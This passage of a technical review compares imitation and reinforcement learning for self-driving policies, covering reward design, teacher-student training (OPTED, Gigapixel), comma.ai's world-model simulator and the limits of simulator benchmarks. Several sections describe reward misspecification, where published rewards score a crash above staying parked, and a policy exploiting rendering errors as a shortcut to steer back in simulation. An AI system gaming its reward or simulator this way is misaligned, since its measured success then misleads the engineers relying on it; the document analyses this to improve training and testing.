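|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
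| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest scenes. On unselected scenes it failed slightly more often than MGAIL, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs, and it covered less distance. The reward therefore helped where there was little to learn from the logs, but made performance somewhat worse in ordinary traffic.

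Log replay explains part of that drawback. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. A car that drives more slowly than the human did is more likely to be hit this way. A small reward for progress made BC-SAC cover more ground with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse, so engineers who add this reward again have to weigh progress against collisions.

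The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. All the policies in the table trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. When trained on all scenes instead, behaviour cloning failed in 9.74% of the hardest test scenes and MGAIL in 7.28%, so selecting hard scenes alone removed about two fifths of their failures. The selection relied on a classifier that predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash. Selecting scenes this way is an indirect reward, but the loss can remain pure imitation.

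### Scoring drives that have already happened

A reward can also help without closed-loop training. In offline reinforcement learning, a program computes the reward for every recorded step, a value network learns to estimate the total future reward, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. The network may overestimate the value of actions that don't appear in the logs. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) counters this by lowering the estimates for actions in general and raising them for recorded actions.

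*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared CQL with cloning using the same Waymo data and network. The reward combined progress along the route with penalties for short time to collision and harsh manoeuvres. In 1,000 unseen scenes, CQL raised the success rate from 17.3% to 54.4% and cut collisions from 31.1% to 4.1%.

The cloned policy was weak compared with those in Lu and colleagues' tests on unselected scenes, which collided or left the road in about 4% of segments, though the simulator and data were different. About 41% of CQL's runs also need explaining, because they neither crashed nor left the road but still didn't count as successes. The result doesn't contradict the proof that offline reinforcement learning can fail just as cloning does. That proof uses logs with no variation in the direction that matters, while logs of some 200,000 real scenes contain at least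 some.

### When crashing halfway scores more than staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tested published driving rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nearly everybody would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher total. One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less.

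The reward published with CARLA in 2017 is one of them. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h by which the car speeds up. A total wreck costs 0.00002 points, and ending up entirely on the pavement or entirely in the opposite lane costs 2. On a 1 km route at 60 km/h, the totals are:

| Drive | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway, in the opposite lane | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
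| Arrives safely | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |

Under this formula, wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Raising the crash penalty $K$ above 501 makes a crash halfway through a drive score worse than staying parked, but the formula may still score a dangerous driver above a parked car. Suppose a policy completes $n$ drives for every one that ends in a crash halfway. Driving scores better than parking if $1003\,n+501-K>0$. With $K=1{,}504$, the break-even point is one crash per completed drive. Moving it to one crash per 100,000 km would require a penalty of about 100 million.

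None of the nine rewards came close to that. Knox and colleagues calculate that even under the strictest one, driving scores better than parking unless the car crashes more than about once per kilometre. That is roughly 2,000 times the crash rate they estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Their calculation leaves out the discount factor, which nearly all the original papers used in training.

Designers have reason to keep the crash penalty low, since a new policy crashes constantly. With a penalty of 100 million, it would soon learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. Starting from a competent cloned policy also helps, because it crashes less.

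In a survey of 19 papers, 13 used rewards that judged how the car drove instead of the outcome, for example by penalising every lane change. A car that changed lanes to give a pedestrian more room would lose points. All eight teams that explained how they chose their reward had adjusted it by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and scenes used to tune it.

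Later reviews suggest that the problem persists. *A Review of Reward Functions* (2024) still finds that reward design gets too little attention, and notes that what counts as good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right moment.

The starting reward suggested in NVIDIA's guide to AlpaGym, a framework for reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, passes the parked-car test. It is 1 times progress, minus 10 for a collision, minus 5 for leaving the road and minus 0.01 times the distance from the recorded path. If progress runs from 0 to 1, and ignoring the distance term, a safe drive earns 1, a parked car 0 and a drive that crashes halfway −9.5. At 9.5 safe drives per crash, driving therefore scores the same on average as staying parked. With 20-second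 scenes, that is one crash in a little over three minutes. The reward may still be useful for training, but reaching its maximum is little evidence that a car is fit for the road.

### Why trial and error costs more with cameras

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of trials, and each one takes little compute when the simulator only moves boxes on a map. GigaFlow (2025) trains in such a simulator by self-play, meaning that copies of the same policy drive all the cars. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) trains its own version, a policy with 2.7 million parameters, for 25 billion steps. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other aspects of driving. The program draws new reward weights for each car in each episode and gives them to the policy as an input, so a single policy learns both cautious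 and aggressive driving. Engineers don't have to fix the reward weights before training, but they still have to choose some when the policy drives.

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) reports that GigaFlow achieved lower infraction rates than human drivers. CaRL also trains on a simplified view, a map drawn from above, and its title describes its rewards as "simple". Neither policy could drive from camera images without a separate system to turn them into such a map.

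For a camera policy, the simulator has to render every view and a much larger network has to process it. RAD (2025) uses 3D reconstructions of real scenes. AlpaGym uses AlpaSim's reconstructions and a policy with 10 billion weights, which is too large to train on one GPU. The full public set of scenes takes up about 1.5 terabytes. NVIDIA's guide gives no driving results. Da Col and colleagues judge that nobody has yet shown reinforcement learning on camera input at the scale that better-than-human driving would require.

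More trials also help little if nothing happens in them. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* found that policies learned more from scenarios designed around a particular interaction, such as a merge, than from ordinary flowing traffic. Policies trained on fewer variations of each scenario drove less safely. A collision penalty provides no training signal when there is nothing to hit, so engineers have to design the scenarios as well as the reward.

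### A teacher with a reward and a student without one

OPTED splits the work between two simulators. A small teacher learns by reinforcement learning on maps and boxes, where trials are cheap. A camera-based student then drives in AlpaSim and learns from the teacher's labels by imitation. The teacher's reward at each step is

$$r_t=\mathbf{1}_{\text{lane}}\,\Delta RC_t+w_g\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}-w_c\mathbf{1}_{\text{coll}}-w_o\mathbf{1}_{\text{off}}$$

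$\Delta RC_t$ is the newly completed share of the route, counted only while the car is near a lane centre and pointing along the lane. The other terms are a small bonus for reaching points on the human's recorded path and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. An infraction doesn't end the episode, so the teacher keeps incurring penalties until it gets the car out of trouble. This matters because the teacher will have to label other drivers' mistakes.

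After the teacher's training, the weights stay fixed and the following loop begins:

1. The student drives 32 scenes in AlpaSim from rendered camera views.
2. A program copies each state it reaches into the map simulator, where the teacher drives on from there while the other road users replay their logs.
3. The teacher's path becomes the target trajectory for that state.
4. The student trains on the 512 most recent drives, with more weight on the part of the plan that the controller actually uses.

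This is DAgger with a learned expert. The student's loss measures only its distance from the teacher's path.

Da Col and colleagues applied OPTED to LTFv6, a TransFuser model from the LEAD study, and to VaVAM, which grew out of a video model and uses a single front camera. They compared it with cloning the human drives as rendered in AlpaSim and with a partial version of RoaD, which uses the recorded human path as the correction. Each method trained the same part of the network for two passes through 1,669 scenes. The tests used 441 other scenes, and the results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs:

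| Model and training | Scene score | Kilometres per infraction | At-fault collisions | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 as released | 26.5 | 0.23 | 10.2% | 4.34 m |
| + cloning | 12.8 | 0.24 | 26.0% | 0.60 m |
| + RoaD, recovery only | 32.9 | 0.42 | 17.1% | 0.75 m |
| + OPTED | 41.8 | 0.43 | 23.4% | 1.67 m |
| VaVAM as released | 3.9 | 0.08 | 18.6% | 6.78 m |
| + cloning | 25.2 | 0.18 | 12.8% | 4.43 m |
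| + RoaD, recovery only | 30.7 | 0.22 | 11.0% | 4.92 m |
| + OPTED | 37.1 | 0.25 | 13.5% | 6.20 m |

Cloning reduced LTFv6's open-loop error by 86% but halved its scene score. For VaVAM, cloning accounted for nearly two thirds of the total gain, probably because the released model had not been adapted to rendered images or to these roads.

On AlpaSim's private challenge scenes, OPTED raised LTFv6's score from 25.1 to 32.2 and VaVAM's from 6.7 to 35.8, so the improvement isn't specific to the public test scenes.

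### A higher score with more collisions

OPTED had the best scene score for both models, but the RoaD variant had fewer at-fault collisions. With LTFv6, the difference is about 28 of the 441 scenes. The two rankings can differ because AlpaSim gives a scene a score of zero for any serious failure, whether the car hits a pedestrian or leaves the 4-metre corridor around the human's path on an empty road.

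Da Col and colleagues point out that the collision rates are not adjusted for how far each car drove. A car that leaves the road after 50 metres never reaches the junction where it might have hit something. This, they argue, is why LTFv6's collision rate more than doubled under OPTED while its rate of leaving the road nearly halved. They say it collided about as often per kilometre as before.

The distance between infractions takes this into account by counting collisions and departures from the road but not from the corridor. By that measure OPTED and the RoaD variant are practically tied, at 0.43 and 0.42 km for LTFv6 and 0.25 and 0.22 km for VaVAM. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. OPTED's lead in the scene score must therefore come largely from staying in the corridor and getting further along the route. Those are real improvements, but they don't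 show that a reward-trained teacher makes the car safer than the recorded human path does.

RoaD was also at a disadvantage because its full version needs a model that can sample many trajectories. Both models here produce a single plan, so Da Col and colleagues could use only RoaD's recovery mode. A comparison on a model that can sample would be fairer. Igl worked on both methods, so the team probably used the recovery mode because of the models, not to make RoaD look bad.

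For VaVAM, a change that involved no training had a larger effect than the choice between the two methods. The model doesn't receive the car's speed, and on motorways it plans as if the car were going slower than it is. These plans imply hard braking, which AlpaSim's standard controller turned into swerves. When Da Col and colleagues limited the combined braking and sideways acceleration to what the tyres can provide, the OPTED version's score rose from 37.1 to 50.6.

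The teacher leaves room for improvement too. It scored 64.8 when it drove in AlpaSim under the same conditions. Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-weight model, scored 55.2 from camera images and caused collisions in only 4.8% of scenes, but took almost a second to compute each plan.

### A thousand times fewer trials, not counting the teacher's

To compare OPTED with direct reinforcement learning, Da Col and colleagues gave the student the same map and boxes as the teacher instead of camera images. They first trained the student by behavior cloning, then improved it with either the teacher's labels (OPTED) or the teacher's reward (reinforcement learning). OPTED needed 6,800 nine-second episodes to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

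| Policy | Scene score | Kilometres per infraction | Difference from human jerk, forwards | Difference from human jerk, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.3 | 3.17 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Cloned student | 68.2 | 0.25 | 3.77 | 0.91 |
| + reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 3.47 | 1.89 | 3.26 |
| + OPTED | 93.0 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

The last two columns measure how far the distribution of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is from that of human drivers. Reinforcement learning produced the longest distance between infractions, because the student could exceed its teacher. It also made the student's sideways motion less human-like than OPTED did. Compared with the clone, both methods made sideways motion less human-like and forward motion more human-like.

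The count of 6,800 leaves out the 22 million episodes that the teacher needed. With those included, OPTED uses more episodes than the other method to train this one student. It still saves time because most of its episodes run outside the slow camera simulation. On eight H100 processors, AlpaSim took 524 seconds to produce 32 camera drives of 20 seconds with VaVAM. At that rate, 6.2 million nine-second episodes would take about a year and a half, and 6,800 would take 14 hours. The teacher's training took about a day on one consumer graphics card, plus six hours to adapt it to the AlpaSim scenes, and the same teacher can label the states of any number of students.

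It is unknown whether the factor of a thousand also holds for driving from camera images. A student that drives from images lacks some of the information its teacher has, so it may need more labels or never drive as well as the teacher. Reinforcement learning from images may also need more trials.

### Learning from a teacher in traffic made of copies

Rowe and colleagues also trained a camera-based student on labels from a reward-trained teacher. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws cars as plain boxes and lanes as strips instead of reconstructing real scenes, and it renders about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM at the same image size. The student drives every car in the scene, so each car supplies training examples. The teacher labels each state the student reaches by driving on from it in a parallel copy of the simulator.

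A small camera network trained this way reached a given level of driving in about 3,000 times fewer steps than one trained directly with reinforcement learning. This comparison again excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps. To adapt the larger students to real images, Rowe and colleagues froze the part of the network that plans and retrained only the part that interprets images. They trained it on pairs of a real photograph and a Gigapixel drawing of the same scene, without using human trajectories as targets.

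They then tested the single-plan version of the student in HUGSIM's photorealistic scenes, where the driving score combines safety with route completion:

| Training before the move to real images | HUGSIM driving score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning in Gigapixel | 18.6 |
| DAgger, with the student driving one car | 30.1 |
| DAgger, with the student driving every car | 33.2 |

Labels for the student's own states account for most of the difference, and self-play adds about 3 points. The same network cloned directly from human drives scored 20.7.

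The advantage was smaller with a student that proposes 64 trajectories and picks one, which scored 38.5 against 35.7 for its cloned counterpart. In the most hostile traffic, the cloned version scored higher, at 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues watched these drives and found that the clone tended to drive fast and outrun the cars that were trying to hit it, while their own policy gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the clone's collisions averaged 5.27 metres per second and their policy's averaged 1.95. A driving score that counts collisions equally regardless of speed does not reflect this difference.

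Gigapixel's boxes can't represent debris, bad weather or unusual obstacles, so the student has to learn about these elsewhere. Its pedestrians and cyclists follow logged paths, so self-play can't teach the policy how they react, only how copies of itself do.

### How the teacher's reward reaches the student

In OPTED, the student's loss includes no driving score, but a side experiment by Da Col and colleagues shows that the teacher's reward still affects how the student drives. They trained two teachers with the same network. One received a sparse reward for reaching the goal, and the other was also rewarded for progress along the way. Students with identical architecture and loss then learned from each teacher. The sparse-reward teacher's student drove 1.75 km between infractions, and its sideways jerk differed from that of human drivers by 13.14. The other student drove 2.08 km between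 infractions and drove more smoothly, with a jerk difference of 7.90.

A higher-scoring teacher wasn't always better to learn from. Two teachers scored about 97, compared with 93.3 for the one OPTED finally used, but their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between infractions as the teachers did. The final teacher's student drove 90% as far. Da Col and colleagues attribute this partly to memory, since the two higher-scoring teachers based decisions on earlier states that the student couldn't reconstruct from its current view. They chose the final reward and network based on how well the students drove, which is close to the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues warn about.

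OPTED therefore shows that a camera policy can use imitation alone to learn skills discovered by reinforcement learning, but not that it could have learned them if nobody had written a reward. In the terms used here, the reward is indirect, as it is for a student that copies Think2Drive's demonstrations. Rowe and colleagues accurately describe their method as free of human trajectory supervision, but that description concerns human examples, not rewards. Their student with 64 proposals also selects the proposal with the highest predicted PDM Score, so a second handcrafted score directly affects its driving.

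The RoaD variant gives a rough idea of how much was possible without a driving score, since its targets came from the policy's own plans and the human's path. It raised LTFv6 by 6.4 points, compared with 15.3 for OPTED, and VaVAM by 26.8 points, compared with 33.2. The difference isn't necessarily due to the reward, because OPTED also let the student drift freely and supplied a target made for the state it had reached, which a teacher without a reward could also do. Separating these causes would require an equally skilled teacher that had learned without a driving score, and none of these studies had one.

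## Do the gains carry over from simulation to the road?

At least one commercial product, comma.ai's openpilot, uses a driving policy trained on labels from a teacher network. The teacher learned from recorded human driving, without a driving score. The policy drives in a simulator during training and in customers' cars afterwards.

### Ten seconds before the drift

comma.ai's first steering model was a behaviour clone, and its errors compounded on real roads. geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that it drove for perhaps ten seconds before drifting to one side of the lane. (geohot is the online name of George Hotz, who founded the company.) The first remedy was a second network that located the lane lines. Its output corrected the steering command $f_{\text{steer}}$:

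$$\text{steering}=f_{\text{steer}}(o)-\alpha\,\frac{p_{\text{left}}+p_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

Here $p_{\text{left}}$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ are the sideways positions of the lane lines relative to the car. Positions to the left are negative, and positive steering turns the car left. If the car is 20 cm right of centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide, the lines are at −1.95 and 1.55 metres. Their average is −0.20, so the correction adds $0.20\,\alpha$ of left steering.

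This approach needs no examples of recovery, but it needs lane lines, which have no clear definition and couldn't guide the car around turns. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the company replaced this approach in 2021 with models that trained on their own driving in simulation and didn't use lane lines.

### Moving the recorded pixels

comma.ai's older simulator is reprojective: it estimates how far away each part of a recorded image is, then moves the pixels to where a displaced camera would have captured them. The policy can therefore leave the human's path and receive a matching view. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, limit such deviations to less than about 4 metres, because the rendering errors grow with distance.

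Suppose the simulator places a parked car 12 metres away when it is really 10. If the camera moves 20 cm sideways, the car appears 0.2 degrees from its correct position. If the camera moves 3 metres, the error is 2.7 degrees. The larger movement may also expose the space behind the car, which the original camera never recorded.

These errors grow with distance from the human's path, so the policy can use them to estimate how far it has strayed and steer back without learning to recognise the lane. Real camera images don't contain these errors, so this shortcut fails on the road. comma.ai defended against it by writing more simulator rules or restricting how much information the policy could extract from the images, and reports that the risk of the policy exploiting such shortcuts limited improvements to it.

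The source of the labels also changed. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the model used to predict where a human would be, and model predictive control (MPC), an optimiser, computed a feasible way to get there. comma.ai later used MPC during training to produce the steering labels, and had to tune it to be aggressive enough but not too aggressive. Such an optimiser normally picks the trajectory with the lowest weighted cost, so these labels probably contained an indirect reward.

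### A teacher with access to the future

The world model replaced MPC as the source of labels in version 0.10 and replaced the reprojective simulator in version 0.11. kvynlim, in *comma.ai openpilot*, dates these releases to August 2025 and March 2026. The world model is a network with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, or about 42,000 hours. It predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's action. It also receives one second of images from later in the recording, which Goff and colleagues use as an anchor. Training in version 0.11 works as follows:

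1. Take two seconds of a human drive as the starting point and a later second of the same drive as the anchor.
2. Let the latest saved policy drive from the starting point. The world model generates the images that follow from its actions.
3. At each step, have the world model predict the action that would lead from the current situation to the anchor.
4. Train the policy to output that action without access to the anchor.

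With $o_{\le t}$ for the images so far, $o_F$ for the anchor and $p_\phi$ for the world model, the target and the training objective are

$$\hat a_t\sim p_\phi(a_t\,|\,o_{\le t},o_F),\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o\,\sim\,\text{rollouts of }\pi_\theta}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\hat a_t,\pi_\theta(o_{\le t})\big)\big]$$

If the car has drifted 20 cm to the right and the anchor shows it in the lane centre a few seconds later, the action that connects the two is a slight left turn. This resembles DAgger, with the world model as a privileged teacher that has access to what happened later. By comma.ai's description, the loss, the teacher and the labels use no numerical score of driving, so the training is strictly reward-free unless the company selects its data by such a score.

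The method has weaknesses that a separate expert would not have. The same network generates both the situation and its label, so an error in how it models cars' motion could affect both without any visible contradiction. The anchor also influences the simulated world. comma.ai's companion post, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, points out simulated frames in which a traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. A red light might therefore change in time for a policy that approaches it too fast.

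The simulator also compounds its own errors, because it generates each image from earlier generated ones. comma.ai trains it with a varied noise level to make it more tolerant of these errors. The company expects a policy smaller than the simulator not to cheat, but reports no supporting experiment in the release notes.

### What comma.ai tested

Goff and colleagues trained policies in both simulators and tested them in MetaDrive. Its images come from neither training simulator, so reprojection errors couldn't help a policy there. They also collected field data from 500 openpilot users and concluded that training in either simulator can produce a policy that drives without hand-coded driving rules. In the field, the learned policy only steered the car, while a conventional adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

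For version 0.11, comma.ai displaced the simulated car by 1 metre and let the policy recover. Recovery from noise improved with more training. The company also disturbs the policy's actions and observations during training, for example by adding steering errors and delays, and calls this essential for robustness in the real world. Training runs in the reprojective simulator could start with the car already off course, but training in the world model required the noise to start at zero, so *openpilot 0.10.3* made that change.

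These tests address recovery directly, but only in simulation. The field data are harder to interpret, because people choose where to use a driver-assistance system and take over for many reasons. Comparing versions 0.10 and 0.11 with earlier models also can't show what closed-loop training adds, because comma.ai had already been training its models on their own driving since 2021.

### Speed control came later

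openpilot has two driving modes. Since *openpilot 0.9.0*, Experimental mode has let the learned model choose the speed, including for bends and traffic lights, while a separate policy keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead. In version 0.10, the world model's labels covered steering in both modes but speed only in Experimental mode. The standard mode, called Chill, kept the classical policy for following other vehicles. comma.ai's stated goal for version 1.0 is to bring learned speed control to Chill mode.

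The simulator contributed to the delay. Reprojection could represent only small differences in speed, so the policy had few examples of slowing down or speeding up to a suitable speed and didn't reliably drive at reasonable speeds on motorways. The world model allows larger differences. The new policy settled on a suitable speed more confidently than earlier models when comma.ai started it at various speeds on an empty simulated motorway.

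comma.ai reports that people using its nightly test version now prefer Experimental mode to openpilot's adaptive cruise control. This is the company's own usage data from volunteers who chose to install unfinished software. It shows what they like, not how often they had to brake for the car. Version 0.11 also keeps a fallback that relies on a separate estimate of the vehicle ahead.

Braking is also the subject of a federal investigation. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026, covering about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. The regulator's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles.

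The regulator has not reached a final finding and, according to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, still has to verify the system's status in each crash. Comma.ai reported that the device in the fatal Louisiana crash appeared to be running third-party software. 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains that on some cars openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's cruise control brakes. The crashes therefore don't support definite conclusions about world-model training, and failing to brake for a stopped vehicle isn't necessarily a compounding error. They do show why evidence about steering can't replace evidence about speed control.

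### What larger companies disclose

Larger companies say more about their simulators and models than about how they train the systems they deploy, and Karkus and colleagues report gaps between research and industry practice. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously and billions more in simulation. Its new world model can start from a real event and continue with generated camera and laser data. The simulated mileage doesn't show whether the driving policy learns from it by imitation or from a reward. Waymo's researchers have published studies of both methods, but the company's cars don't necessarily use the policies from those studies.

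NVIDIA says other developers can use its Alpamayo 2 Super model to teach a smaller policy, judge driving or produce training data. That describes a development tool and gives no evidence about a deployed car. NVIDIA released the weights of the earlier Alpamayo 1, but KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the company did not release the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe. Without those, outsiders can test the model but can't determine which part of its training made it robust.

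### Other cars that never react

Most of the photorealistic results described earlier rely on log replay, which can be too harsh or too lenient. It was too harsh on BC-SAC. Replayed vehicles sometimes hit its car because the car was no longer where the human had been.

Suppose the policy turns left in front of an oncoming car and clears its path with 0.3 seconds to spare. In log replay, the oncoming car continues exactly as recorded and the test registers no collision. On the road, its driver might have braked hard or swerved. The policy can also benefit from courtesy that was shown to the human driver, because a driver who slowed to let the human merge will slow again however badly the policy signals its intention.

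Replaying recorded traffic can distort a comparison between a clone and a policy with closed-loop training. The clone drifts further from the recorded positions and times, so the traffic around it becomes less and less realistic. Some of the other policy's measured advantage may therefore come from better timing relative to cars that can't react. Reactive traffic avoids this problem only if the simulated drivers react as real ones do.

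### Images and controllers

Neural reconstruction, like reprojection, has to estimate surfaces the original cameras never recorded. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues discarded RoaD rollouts more than 4 metres from the logged path, about the same limit comma.ai set for reprojection. That is enough room to test a small drift, but not the later stages of an uncorrected one.

The size of the measured gain also depends on the images, since RoaD's gain was only about half as large with a renderer not used in training. Images from a real camera would differ again, with rain, glare and dirt on the lens.

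The controller can matter as much as the training. As with VaVAM, plans that require too much braking can make AlpaSim's controller swerve, because it follows the planned positions with no penalty for steering. *Lao Siji* spun in 32 of the 433 test scenes when its raw plans went straight to the controller, and in none when its own layer of speed rules was placed between them.

The measured gain from closed-loop training was also more than twice as large with raw plans as with the layer, because the layer had already prevented many of the weaker policy's failures. We can't predict the gain in a particular car from either result, because cars respond to steering commands with different delays, which openpilot now estimates for each car while driving.

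### Choosing the best of fifty

Repeated testing on the same scenes can produce an apparent gain without any real improvement. For *Lao Siji*, training the same recipe with different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.009. With that much variation, a team that trained 50 equally good versions and published the highest score would overstate the average by about 0.020. Confirming a difference that small requires a fresh set of scenes. The 0.142 gain from closed-loop training is far too large to explain this way, but the 0.027 gain from its last three rounds is not much larger than 0.020.

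KE:SAI, which released version 0.2 of py123d_garage, has published a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures, which makes it easier to judge how much the final score depends on selection among them. It also criticises fully open driving models that need separately tuned weights for each benchmark, and it evaluates its own 68-million-parameter policy on six benchmarks. It reports that this policy beats both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. Agreement between several simulators makes it less likely that a policy was tuned to one of them, but the simulators can still share the same unrealistic assumptions about traffic.

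### What a correlation can hide

The direct way to validate a simulator is to drive several policies both in it and on the road, then compare the results. A high correlation would be encouraging, but it can hide the differences that matter here. Take five invented policies:

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Interventions per 1,000 km on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5 |
| B | 3% | 4 |
| C | 4% | 3 |
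| D | 5% | 2 |
| E | 30% | 30 |

The correlation of 0.98 comes almost entirely from E, which performs badly both in simulation and on the road. The simulator ranks the other four policies, all of them good, in exactly the reverse of their real order. To tell whether closed-loop training improved an already competent policy, a team needs a simulator that predicts the difference between two similar versions. Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger in both a simulator and a real car, but a kilometre of driving per method is too little to show whether the simulator predicts such differences.

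The shipped version of openpilot is used on real roads but does badly in simulation. It cannot turn at junctions, and in AlpaSim it tends to plan ever lower speeds until it stops. On HUGSIM it had the lowest overall score of seven models but the best collision score, because it often stalled before reaching anything it could hit. Benchmarks that test openpilot on tasks it was not built for are poor predictors of how well it does its job.

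### A road test for compounding errors

A useful road test would compare the same network before and after closed-loop training, in the same car with the same controller. The two versions would alternate on the same routes, and safety drivers would follow a written takeover rule without knowing which version was running. Otherwise, a driver who trusts the new version might wait longer before taking over.

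For each intervention, the test should record how long the policy had been driving since the last human correction, because interventions per kilometre alone mix drift with missed traffic lights and other drivers' mistakes. If errors compound, lane departures should be rare just after a handover and more frequent later, as happened with comma.ai's first model after ten seconds. Closed-loop training should flatten that rise. Failures to recognise an unusual obstacle would not become more frequent with time since the handover.

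On a closed track, engineers could also start the car 20 cm off centre or pointing slightly out of its lane and check whether it returns. This would test recovery without waiting for an error, though the engineers would again be choosing the size and direction of the offsets.

The distance needed to detect an improvement on the road depends on how rare interventions are. If the clone needs an intervention every 100 km and closed-loop training halves that rate, each version has to drive about 4,600 km for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the clone needs one every 10,000 km, the distance is 460,000 km per version. TechRadar puts openpilot's total distance at about 650 million km, so a fleet of that size could drive far enough, but only if its drivers followed a common protocol.
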